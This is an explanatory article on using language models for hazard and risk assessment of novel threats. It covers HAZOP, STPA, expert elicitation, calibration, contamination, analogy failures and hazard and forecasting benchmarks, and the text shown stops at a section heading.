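# Language models in hazard and risk assessment of novel threats, and the role of human review

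## What a hazard and risk assessment is, and when a threat is novel

A hazard and risk assessment is an organised attempt to work out, before anyone is hurt, what harm could come from an industrial plant, a product, a disease or a computer system, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Chemical engineers, nuclear regulators, public health agencies and security teams each have their own versions. Most draw on records of past accidents and on expert judgement. When a danger is unfamiliar, there are fewer records, so assessors rely more on judgement. In recent years, some have also begun to consult language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text that produce text in response to a request.

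### The stages of an assessment

Suppose a company wants to build a battery storage site beside a primary school, and the local council must decide whether to allow it. The site would be a row of steel containers full of lithium-ion cells. All the figures in this example are invented.

The assessor begins by listing hazards. A hazard is a source or condition that can cause harm, such as the flammable liquid in the cells, the toxic smoke from burning cells, or the high voltage. Systems engineers often use a narrower definition. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) define a hazard as a potential condition of the system that may contribute to a loss under worst-case assumptions about the system or its surroundings. "Flammable gas has built up inside a closed container" fits that definition. Whether the gas hurts anyone depends on whether a spark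 ignites it and who is nearby.

Assessors then estimate likelihood and severity. It is hard to estimate directly how often smoke from the site would injure pupils, so they break the accident into steps. An event tree starts from one initiating event and branches according to what then works or fails. A fault tree starts from the bad outcome and works backward through the combinations of failures that could produce it, joined by AND and OR. Suppose a container catches fire once in 100 years, the sprinklers fail in one fire out of five, the wind blows towards the school a quarter of the time and pupils are present a fifth of the time. Multiplying these gives 1 in 10,000 per year. This is valid only if each fraction is the probability of that step given the steps before it. If fires start mostly on hot afternoons, when the school's windows are open and the pupils are in, the true figure is higher.

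Risk means the possible harms from a hazard, each with its likelihood and severity. Engineers often compress that list into one number. NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), a study of five American nuclear plants by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that specialists know by its number, NUREG-1150, computes the risk of a given kind of harm as a sum over all the accidents that the analysts postulated:

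risk = Σ (frequency of the accident × its consequence)

If the smoke accident would injure 100 people, it adds 1/10,000 × 100, or 0.01, expected injuries a year. A milder accident that is ten times as likely and injures ten people adds the same amount. Few parents would regard the two as equal, which is a good reason to keep the list as well as the sum.

The assessment ends with a risk characterisation, a statement of what may happen, how likely it is, how severe it would be and how sure the assessor is. For the school, the assessor might write: "Smoke could injure up to 100 people. The best estimate is 1 in 10,000 a year, but anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is plausible, because nobody has measured how often these sprinklers fail against this type of cell." The reason for the uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. NRC analysts gave probability distributions instead of single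 best estimates, and described each by its mean, median and 5th and 95th percentiles. They warned that any one of these figures can mislead, since a few high values can dominate the mean of a very broad distribution.

After the assessment, the council decides whether to refuse the site, move it, or require a wall and a better sprinkler system. An estimate of likelihood can't settle whether 1 in 10,000 a year is acceptable next to a school, because that is a question about values.

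### HAZOP and STPA

The first stage, listing possible accidents, limits all the others because analysts can't estimate the risk of an accident they haven't listed. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical probabilistic risk assessment assumes people can identify in advance how a system can fail. The NRC advised caution with any estimated risk at or below one in ten million per reactor-year, because events outside the study could matter more. Engineers have developed structured methods to make such omissions rarer.

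In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, a team divides a process into parts and applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "none" to each, looking for dangerous deviations. One part of the battery site is the loop that pumps coolant past the cells. Here, "none" means no coolant flow. The team asks what could cause that (a dead pump, a shut valve), what would follow (one cell overheats and ignites its neighbours) and what safeguards already exist (a temperature alarm). It then asks the same questions about "less" flow, and works through the rest of the plant in the same way. The guide words make the team consider deviations it would otherwise skip, but the people in the room still have to recognise the consequences.

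Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, to look for unsafe control actions and interactions as well as broken parts. The analyst draws the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, then asks whether each command could lead to a hazard if the controller does not provide it, provides it too early or too late, stops it too soon or applies it too long. Diemert and Weber applied this method to a water heater, asking, for example, whether switching on the heating element too early could push the outflow above 90 degrees. At the battery site, a smoke detector might switch off the fans to starve a fire of air. Gas from the hot cells then collects in the container, which explodes after a firefighter opens the door. A search for broken parts alone could easily miss this hazard, because every part worked as its designer intended.

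Both methods require skill. Diemert and Weber note that the results of hazard analysis vary with the analyst's experience, attentiveness, creativity and knowledge of the system.

### Asking experts for the numbers

After listing possible accidents, assessors still have to estimate how often each will happen. Where direct data are missing, they turn to expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. *Common Problems in the Elicitation and Analysis of Expert Opinion* (Meyer and Booker, 1990) describes such opinion as often the only information available on rare or unobserved events. Elicitation is still a last resort, and NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) tells the agency's staff to collect data whenever they can. The guidance describes elicitation as capturing the "center,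 body, and range" of what a technical community already believes, rather than creating new knowledge.

The structure is there because people are poor at this task in known ways. Meyer and Booker report that people give the same failure rate after seeing one failure in 100 trials as after one in 1,000, and that an expert's estimate of how much a quantity varies can be as low as a quarter of the real figure. Any comparison between a language model and experts therefore measures the model against estimates that may themselves be wrong.

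The Delphi method is expert elicitation in rounds. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, trace it to the research organisation RAND in the 1950s. Each expert reads the same briefing and gives an independent estimate with written reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and the main arguments, including those for outlying values. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity keeps a senior or forceful member from swaying the others.

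NUREG-1150 dealt with the same danger differently. Its organisers first warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then prepared their own analyses and met to discuss their methods, but they did not reveal their judgements there, because people shift towards a group's view without noticing. Interviewers asked each expert for probabilities in private, staff combined these with equal weights, and each expert checked the record of their own answers.

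### What elicitation costs

All this is slow. Lorenz and Fritz, citing an earlier guide to the method, say that a typical three-round Delphi takes three to four months and that the experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour.

NUREG-1150 is the usual example of an expensive assessment. The first draft appeared in February 1987, a second in June 1989 and the final version in December 1990. Accounts differ on how many experts took part. Lorenz and Fritz write of several hundred, but NRC describes seven panels of 3 to 10 members, which makes 70 at most. The larger figure perhaps counts everybody who worked on the project. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* describes a large nuclear safety study, apparently the same one, in which about 40 experts gave roughly 1,000 probability distributions, or about 25 each. The experts had between one and four months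 to prepare.

Some of that effort went into repairing the nuclear safety study's early elicitation, a less demanding exercise that relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff and that peer reviewers criticised strongly. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* likewise presents the formal process as a response to criticism of the 1987 draft and of the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The training, private sessions and documentation were added to meet the reviewers' objections, so a faster method that drops them needs another way to meet those objections.

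Cost is nevertheless the main reason for turning to language models. A school board or a small chemical firm cannot afford to convene a panel, and a security team facing a new kind of attack cannot wait four months for one. Lorenz and Fritz add that a finished study is rarely updated when the evidence changes, because there is seldom money to bring the experts back. They propose a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. A model's answer costs little and arrives within minutes, but that doesn't show whether the answer is good. NRC staff warn against choosing even expert elicitation on cost alone, and the warning applies more strongly to language models, which have a shorter history of use.

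### Three senses of "novel"

People call a threat novel for different reasons, and the reasons have different consequences for anyone who relies on a model.

A threat may have no accident record and still be widely written about. The contribution of melting ice sheets to sea level by 2300 is an extreme case, because nobody has observed anything like it. A panel of specialists nonetheless published estimates in 2019. Like human experts, a language model trained since then has no observed outcomes to learn from, but its training data may well include those estimates and much of the science behind them.

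The threat may also be missing from the model's training data. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data end. Lorenz and Fritz give September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for Claude Opus 4.1, both released later in 2025. Suppose a manufacturer recalled a type of battery cell in the summer of 2025 after a dozen fires. Fire brigades would have an accident record and insurers would have figures, but neither model could take the recall into account unless somebody supplied the notice or let the model search for it. Accidents recorded only in a company's unpublished log are also missing from the training data, whatever their date.

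The remaining possibility is that nobody has tested the model on threats of this kind. Dust explosions in grain silos have a long record and are covered at length in safety textbooks. But if no one has compared a particular model's silo assessments with known outcomes or with competent human work, its user has no measured error rate. A test also measures only the model that was tested. Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT 78 questions about their water heater in 2023, when it ran on GPT-3. A planner who asks a 2026 model about the same heater is using a system that they did not test.

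From here on, "novel threat" means either a threat with little or no accident record or one on which nobody has tested the model's assessments. A gap in the training data is a different problem, and a user can often fill it by supplying documents, but documents cannot replace a missing test. The silo case is also the easiest to overlook, because a fluent answer on a familiar subject gives the reader no reason to doubt it, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgement would have been better (automation bias).

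### Calibration and contamination

An assessor who gives probabilities can be tested for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated assessor gives each of 200 events a 10% chance, about 20 of them happen.

This check mostly fails for rare accidents because there are too few events. If 1,000 sites like the one beside the school ran for ten years, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per year would predict one injurious fire. Zero, one or two fires would be unsurprising at that rate or at twice that rate. Meyer and Booker conclude that experts cannot be fully calibrated, because the feedback that would correct them has to be immediate, frequent and specific to the task. Safety assessors usually lack the feedback of this kind that weather forecasters get.

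The usual workaround is to test the assessor on related questions that do have answers. Cooke and Goossens's *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base* reviews 45 expert panels, nearly all of which included questions from the experts' field whose true values later became available. An expert who does well on those questions earns some trust on the rest. This inference is reasonable, but it weakens as the answerable questions become less similar to the unanswerable one.

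Researchers test language models in the same way, but a model's training data may contain the test's answers, a problem that is much smaller with human panels. This is called contamination, and it can make recall look like judgement. The simplest safeguard is to use test material published after the model's knowledge cutoff. Of the three sets of cybersecurity tasks that Lorenz and Fritz used, two appeared after the cutoffs of both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, while an early version of the third, Cybench, was already public. They also reran the 2019 ice-sheet study, which is older than either cutoff, and argued that a model could not plausibly have memorised projections as far ahead as 2300. However, they compared the models with the panel's estimates, which had been in print for years and could have been in the training data, even though the actual sea level in 2300 could not.

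## How a language model produces an assessment of an unfamiliar hazard

Suppose the company behind the battery site now wants to use a new type of cell that nobody has seen burn outside a laboratory. The council's safety officer describes the site to a language model and asks what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be.

The model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request and the text so far, and picks one, usually a likely one. Those probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust the model until it predicts text well and then adjust it further to give the kind of answer they want. Many recent models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer.

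The model has no separate component for hazard analysis, but to produce a usable assessment it has to identify relevant cases, apply their lessons, break the accident into parts, use any documents the officer supplied, and express likelihood and confidence in words. It may do these tasks in any order, or do two of them in one sentence. Each task fails in a different way when the threat has no close precedent.

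### Recalling similar cases

The hazards a language model lists first will tend to be those that texts about similar sites mention most. For batteries, these are fire, toxic smoke and electric shock. This is a sensible start, but it leaves less room for hazards that few texts describe, such as an explosion after a smoke detector switches off the fans.

The clearest measurements of this preference for the typical come from fiction. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026), researchers generated 20,000 stories, and half of them contained a lighthouse. One example came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was told only to write a story. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced the lighthouse pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories used in the later stage of its training. Apparently, a fairly small set of documents can determine what a model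 writes by default.

A model can produce more than its default answers, though. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The models relied too heavily on a small stock of words, opening phrases and rhymes, but all of them could also produce a long tail of less common material. If hazard lists behave similarly, the model may still be able to name a hazard it left out, and the officer might obtain it by going through the plant part by part with the HAZOP guide words. The parallel is loose, because a request for forty hazards at a described site constrains the answer far more than a request for a story does, so the effect may be weaker for hazard lists.

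Human analysts also favour the familiar, sometimes on purpose. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out to estimate the damage from cyberattacks that use AI. They narrowed down 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, partly by asking which had been common in the past. They acknowledge that this biases their selection towards historically common scenarios, but argue that novel ones probably make up a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That reasoning is fair for setting an annual budget, but it doesn't help someone trying to find novel scenarios.

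### Transfer by analogy

If the model has no cases of the new cell to recall, it has to rely on cases of similar cells. Scientists do this too. In *Detection of Alpha- and Betacoronaviruses in Miniopterus fuliginosus and Rousettus leschenaultii*, researchers found coronaviruses in Sri Lankan bats and judged the danger to people by looking up the closest known relatives in a published risk ranking. One relative, a bat coronavirus called HKU9, ranked 14th out of 887 viruses. The inference holds to the extent that the new virus shares whatever makes its relative dangerous.

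An analogy is false when two cases look alike but have different mechanisms. Suppose the older cells give off a gas that rises, so the usual advice is to put vents in the roof, but the new cells give off a gas that is heavier than air. The site looks the same, with the same containers, but the roof vents now leave the gas at ground level.

Studies of small or older models suggest two reasons why a model might make this mistake. One is that it may rely on association. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) describes a 2023 finding that models did as well as children aged 7 to 12 on simple word analogies, largely by choosing words with related meanings rather than working out the relationship.

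The other is failure to apply a relationship that the model already represents. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models, including Qwen2.5-14B, on analogies such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to George Orwell". The researchers kept only analogies for which the model knew both facts, so missing facts could not explain a wrong answer. In many failures, the relationship "author of" was missing from the model's internal state. In others, the model represented the relationship but failed to apply it to the second pair. The researchers corrected up to 38.1% of one group of persistent failures by moving internal activity from one position in the sentence to another. People, by contrast, usually find it harder to identify the relationship than to apply it. A reviewer may therefore not expect a model to explain correctly that gas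 collects in enclosed spaces and then fail to apply this to the container.

Newer and larger models do much better on analogies. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, asked models to rate how closely each of 20 short narratives paralleled a given one. Some of the 20 were decoys that were only superficially similar. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82, against about 0.35 for two small Llama 3 models, on a scale where 1 means that every true parallel ranks above every decoy. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people were substantially more accurate than every model tested, particularly on "far analogies". McGovern and colleagues give no human scores, so their results do not show whether newer models have closed that gap.

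Each of McGovern and colleagues' lists also contained at least one true parallel, but the safety officer can't be sure that one exists for the new hazard. *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models* (Zhou, Jain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models fail more often in situations unfamiliar from training, even when they can solve a common case that needs the same reasoning. Tests on stories cannot rule out this kind of failure when a model assesses a new battery cell.

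### Breaking the risk into factors

When nobody has a record of the whole accident, a model can estimate its parts and combine them, as an analyst does with an event tree. For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues use four factors:

annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × loss per success

The table uses an invented example, a new kind of invoice fraud against small firms. The middle column gives a model's estimates, and the last column gives the true values, each twice the estimate.

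| Factor | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 200 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 20 |
| Probability of success | 10% | 20% |
| Loss per success | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| **Annual loss** | **$1,000,000** | **$16,000,000** |

Twofold errors in four multiplied factors can produce a 16-fold error in the result (2 × 2 × 2 × 2), even if each error seems tolerable for a new threat. If every true value were half its estimate, the annual loss would be $62,500 instead of the estimated $1 million.

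Errors in opposite directions cancel. If each of the four estimates were equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two, independently of the rest, the total would be exactly right three times in eight, wrong by a factor of four half the time, and wrong by a factor of sixteen one time in eight. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because one model produced all four estimates from the same training data. If those data describe an older and clumsier version of the fraud, all four estimates will probably be too low.

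The factors may also be linked in reality. More criminals will try a fraud that works, for example, but Murray and colleagues say they leave this link out of their calculations. When they simulate the total, however, they draw all the factors from one expert at a time. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so that the range of totals is not too narrow.

Dividing a risk estimate into smaller parts helps only up to a point. Murray and colleagues argue that smaller parts are easier to estimate and show which step matters most. But a model built from named attack routes omits the unnamed ones, which an expert can allow for when asked whether an attacker will get into a network. These omissions deserve particular attention when the threat is novel. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for each small part, and then the combined number describes no real attack.

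Each factor also needs an exact definition. Lorenz and Fritz created panels of simulated experts by telling GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to answer as specialists with given backgrounds. For a question about the size of a ransom, the briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay hand over $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz meant the second figure, but four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from the product of the two, $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, most of the gap between the simulated and human experts closed. If another factor had already included the 30%, multiplying the factors would have counted it twice.

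### Using supplied documents

The officer can attach the manufacturer's test reports or connect the model to a search tool. Usually, software looks for the passages closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the text that the model reads. This can fill gaps left by the knowledge cutoff, but the closest passage may concern the wrong cell.

Lawyers have already encountered this problem. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) reports that legal models without retrieval invented whole citations, while tools with retrieval tend to cite real documents in ways that are out of date or incomplete. An earlier evaluation of commercial legal tools, however, found invented content in a substantial fraction of answers. For the battery site, the equivalent of an out-of-date citation would be citing a real fire test of last year's version of the cell, which is harder to catch than an invented report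 because the test exists.

Retrieval can't supply a figure that nobody has measured. If the council's template has a column for failures per year and the documents don't give the figure, a model may put a plausible number there, because the tables in its training data almost always have one.

Past cases can also distort a judgement even when every document is genuine. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund policy, a borderline request and three similar past cases. When a customer wanted to return a computer game and the past cases were marked "deny", the model refused all six times. It approved all six times after the researchers changed the three decisions to "approve". Across 65 borderline requests, the same change raised the approval rate by about 42 percentage points. Approvals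 also rose for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. With the decisions removed, DeepSeek approved the new request 26 points less often when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved refusal, perhaps because the request looked weaker beside them. When the past cases were variants of a different request, their recorded decisions moved approvals by only 9 points, but their facts still moved approvals by 22. A novel threat resembles this last situation because its file holds no near-copies. Whether hazard ratings behave like refunds remains to be tested, but if they do, a file full of catastrophic explosions could lead a model to rate the new cell as less hazardous.

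### Wording likelihood and confidence

The model produces the phrases at the end of the assessment, such as "unlikely", "1 in 10,000 a year" or "high confidence", in the same way as the rest of the text. Most published safety assessments have a settled, professional tone, and a model can reproduce that tone when assessing a cell that nobody has tested.

The ranges that a model gives for its estimates have the same weakness. When Lorenz and Fritz asked language models simulating experts for plausible ranges on questions with known answers, the ranges contained the true value only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the question set. They warn readers not to treat such ranges as calibrated intervals. The models had detailed evidence to work from, and there is no obvious reason to expect better ranges when evidence is scarce.

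A good explanation is also weak evidence that a model's prediction is right. *ToxReason* (2026) tests how well models reason by analogy, inferring how a chemical harms the kidneys, heart or liver from data on structurally similar compounds. Of the five OpenAI models tested, GPT-5.1 received the highest overall score for its explanations and the lowest average score for its predictions. The differences were small and another language model graded the explanations, so this result doesn't show that explanation quality and predictive accuracy generally diverge. But it suggests that a reader who checks only whether the reasoning sounds right could choose a model that predicts less accurately.

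### Known hazards, new hazards and the SpillOver ranking

A model that does well when tested on several hundred hazards with known outcomes may still be unreliable on a new one. Known hazards come with information that people gathered because the harm happened, which is not available for a new hazard.

SpillOver, a public tool that is not a language model, scores wildlife viruses on 31 weighted factors to estimate which are likely to pass from animals to people and spread. In 2021, its developers reported that the 12 highest-ranked viruses had all already infected people, and presented this as validation of the tool.

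In *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, Budeski and Lipsitch (2025) found that 8 of the 31 factors depended wholly or partly on evidence that a virus had already infected people or spread among them. Their preprint, *Focusing Viral Risk Ranking Tool on Prediction* (2024), lists the eight, which include whether the virus passes from animals to people, whether it passes between people and whether it has caused a pandemic. The three factors to which experts had given the most weight were all among the eight. A virus that had infected people scored highly partly for that reason, and the developers then counted its high score as a successful prediction.

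Budeski and Lipsitch removed the eight factors and recalculated the scores. They used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve to measure how well the scores separated human viruses from the rest. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen human virus scores higher than a randomly chosen non-human one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Seven coronaviruses not known to have infected people entered the top ten, with HKU9, the relative of the Sri Lankan bat virus, in first place.

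Even 0.73 may overstate how well the tool predicts. Scientists study a virus more closely once it has made people ill, and are then likely to find it in more host species and more countries, which can raise the remaining scores. Aiming for 1 is also a problem because, as the preprint points out, a tool that separated the two groups perfectly would imply that the most likely threats had all happened already. A fairer test would score each virus on what scientists knew just before it first infected people, but Budeski and Lipsitch think this would be hard to reconstruct.

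Hindsight is harder to remove from a language model than from a spreadsheet. Researchers could delete eight columns from a spreadsheet, but no one can reliably delete everything written about COVID-19 since 2020 from a trained model. If someone asks a 2026 model to rate the coronaviruses known in 2018, what it learned about COVID-19 will shape its answer, even if the prompt says to ignore the pandemic. Hazards that came to light after the model's knowledge cutoff avoid this problem, but there are few of them at any one time, and each new model has a later cutoff.

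### Three substitutes for an answer key

The true risk of the new cell is unknown, so testers have to rely on indirect checks. Lorenz and Fritz describe three checks of the estimates themselves: accuracy on similar questions with measurable answers, response to added or removed evidence, and agreement with independent experts. They treat failure on either of the first two as disqualifying, and agreement with experts only as supporting evidence.

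The officer could check the model's accuracy by asking it for the fire rates of older cells with published records. If it is wrong by a factor of ten on those, there is no reason to trust its estimate for the new cell. Accurate answers are weaker evidence the more the new cell differs from the old ones. In one of Lorenz and Fritz's own tests, simulated experts predicted the success rates of AI agents on security tasks. The largest deviation came for an agent that outperformed every agent they had been shown, which is the case most like a new threat.

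To check whether an estimate responds to evidence, an officer can change the file and ask the model again. If the officer removes the sprinkler tests and the estimate and its range stay the same, the estimate didn't come from those tests. If a new report finds that the sprinklers often fail, the estimated chance of injury should rise. But a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 9,000 passes this check, and so does a rise to 1 in 10, so the check tests the direction of the change but is a weak test of whether the size is right. Somebody also has to know the right direction beforehand, and with an unfamiliar cell that may be in doubt. A model that responds to good evidence may also respond just as readily to bad evidence. DeepSeek's refund decisions reversed when three recorded decisions changed, although the facts of the cases stayed the same.

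An advantage of checking a model against experts is that they can answer the actual question rather than a stand-in for it. If five battery engineers and the model separately estimate about 1 in 10,000, they have not made unrelated mistakes, though they may all have made the same one. Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong. This is more likely if the engineers' published work was in the model's training data, or if the engineers consulted a model themselves. Asking five language models doesn't solve the problem, because *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites evidence that panels of models converge on open-ended questions. Disagreement can be more useful. In the ransom case, it led Lorenz and Fritz to a badly worded question.

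None of these checks produces the missing answer. Murray and colleagues hope to obtain some real answers by registering predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. A model's estimate could then be tested against a result that nobody knew when the model made it.

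## Hazard benchmarks and forecasts, where the answers are known

The safety officer needs to know whether a model's assessment of the new cells is right before any of them burn. Researchers can score models sooner by asking them hazard questions that have an answer key, or by asking how likely an event is within the next few months. Answer keys cover only hazards that people already understand. Forecasting questions can cover unprecedented events, but someone has to specify the event in advance.

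### Several readings just below their limits

Suppose an air monitor in an office shows 56 parts per million of carbon monoxide, where the limit is 70. Carbon dioxide, fine particles and solvent vapours are also at about 80% of their limits. Each reading is within its limit, but together they suggest the ventilation is failing.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested whether five language models would advise precautions based on sensor readings. Iqbal wrote 60 scenarios and gave each one to every model three times in each of two formats, for a total of 1,800 calls. In 20 scenarios, one sensor was over its limit by 1% to 400%, and the models scored between 97.5% and 100% at detecting it. In another 20, several readings were high but none was over its limit. Iqbal reports that the models listed each of these sensors as within its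 safe range and concluded that the room was safe. The last 20 scenarios tested whether the models could tell one type of hazard from another.

The case for a warning comes from an additive rule that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applies to mixtures:

combined exposure = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each C is a measured concentration and each L is the limit for that substance. A sum above 1 is a concern. If one solvent is at 0.6 of its limit and another is at 0.5, the sum is 1.1, which is a concern even though each solvent is below its limit. The four office readings, from one of Iqbal's examples, add up to 3.23.

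Iqbal based only part of the answer key on this rule, using it for scenarios with chemical sensors and relying on general precautionary practice for those that mix in heat, noise or vibration. Even for chemicals, the rule applies to substances with similar effects on the body. Carbon monoxide stops the blood from carrying enough oxygen, while fine particles mainly damage the lungs and heart, so adding them together is questionable. The limits also serve different purposes, since Iqbal takes the one for carbon monoxide from a list of immediately dangerous concentrations and the one for carbon dioxide from a ventilation standard. A sum of 3.23 therefore doesn't mean three times the safe exposure. The key requires little more than opening a window, which would still be sensible, but no occupational hygienist has checked the key.

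The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, for deciding whether precautions were necessary and for recommending the right actions.

| Model | Decision, several readings high | Decision, one over limit | Action, several readings high | Action, one over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.008 | 0.242 | 0.000 | 0.283 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.167 | 0.769 |
| DeepSeek | 0.208 | 0.217 | 0.592 | 0.764 |
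| Kimi | 0.000 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.131 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.076 |

The decision scores are low even when one sensor was clearly over its limit. Iqbal explains that models lost credit for putting a correct verdict and its justification in separate sentences. For Gemini and DeepSeek, the decision scores hardly differ between the two kinds of scenario, so they are poor evidence that these models are especially weak at judging combined readings. Iqbal reports a highly significant difference for every model, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's scores of 0.208 and 0.217.

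The action scores are more informative. Gemini's score fell from 0.769 to 0.167 when no single sensor was over its limit. DeepSeek still scored 0.592 in those cases, so it must often have recommended some of the right actions. The claim that the models gave almost no warnings therefore does not describe DeepSeek well.

The automatic scoring also has a fault. A model that calls each sensor "within range" in these scenarios has done the arithmetic correctly, yet the arithmetic scores run from 0 to 0.29. Gemini's arithmetic score fell from 1 to 0 after Iqbal corrected the scoring program. Iqbal checked 30 responses by hand and found that the scores matched human judgement, but the low arithmetic scores contradict the paper's description of the answers.

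This single-author study tested fairly old models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B date from 2024, and the label "deepseek-chat" doesn't identify a particular version. The prompt also told the models to compare each sensor with its own limit, which may have discouraged them from considering the readings together. The result is a good reason to try a few combined cases on whichever model a site uses, but it can't reliably predict how a 2026 model would do. Where the additive rule applies, a few lines of ordinary software can compute the sum, and Iqbal suggests adding such a check.

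### Finding hazards in a laboratory

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger test, covering biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. The researchers tested different subsets of 19 models on 765 multiple-choice questions and 3,128 open-ended tasks. The open-ended tasks use 404 descriptions of laboratory scenes. In about half of the tasks, the model lists the hazards in a scene, and in the rest it predicts what would happen after a particular unsafe act.

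GPT-4o answered up to 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85% on predicting consequences. The best score on listing hazards was only 67.85%, by GPT-4o-mini. These models could usually explain what a named mistake would lead to, but they were worse at identifying what might go wrong, which the rest of an assessment depends on.

In one benchmark scene, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. GPT-4o listed flammable vapours, open containers and faulty temperature control, all of which could lead to the same fire. It left out burns from hot containers and harm from breathing the vapour. Models across the benchmark tended to focus on one dramatic hazard and miss others. On average, they scored about 70% on the most common hazards but 53% on mistakes in operating the equipment.

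GPT-4o-mini's first place depended on its longer lists, which gave it more chances to match the key. When the researchers required exactly 3, 5 or 10 hazards per question, GPT-4o and o3-mini both overtook it. Anyone comparing hazard lists from two models should therefore fix the number of entries. Asking for more hazards still helps, but scores rose more between three and five hazards than between five and ten.

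When Zhou and colleagues gave the models passages from a standard retrieval system, scores fell for most of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They suspect that general safety advice, though accurate, distracted the models from details of the scene. The battery site's officer would run the same risk by attaching a whole safety manual, but perhaps less risk by attaching a single test report on the right cell.

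GPT-4o also drafted the test's text-only questions and the scenes, which human experts then checked and corrected, so the test may suit GPT-4o's way of describing hazards. The newest models in these results, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from January 2025, and most are older, so the scores are best read as a record of how earlier models performed. A 2026 model could score better because its training data included the benchmark, which has long been public.

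### Asking about events that have not happened

*ForecastBench* (2024), a continuously updated test of forecasting, rules out contamination by using only questions whose answers are still unknown when a model submits its forecasts.

Testing a model on past events is easier than testing it on future ones, but less reliable. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, cites an experiment in which researchers told models to pretend they did not know an outcome. This left a gap of 52% in the models' scores. A search tool can also return articles published after the event. The synthesis casts doubt on several early claims that models had matched the best human forecasters, because most relied on tests on past events.

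ForecastBench's accuracy measure builds on the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

In October 2025, superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) scored 0.081 on ForecastBench, where lower is better, and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast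 on questions from prediction markets. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post from Lightning Rod, a company that builds forecasting models, noted that the superforecaster median still ranked first overall that month.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data don't show a difference. The human forecasts also date from 2024, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for the difficulty of questions that the humans never saw. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with human forecasts from a fixed point in time. Good Judgment works with human forecasters and so has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

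Another weakness of the market questions is that ForecastBench gives some entrants the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers, who found that GPT-4.5 largely copied the price, with a median difference of half a percentage point. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined every entrant with enough settled market questions and found that none had reliably beaten the price, after allowing for the number of entrants tested. The superforecaster median hadn't either. A model assessing a novel threat has no price to copy, because nobody runs a market on, for example, whether a particular battery site will catch fire.

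### Professionals and bots on the same questions

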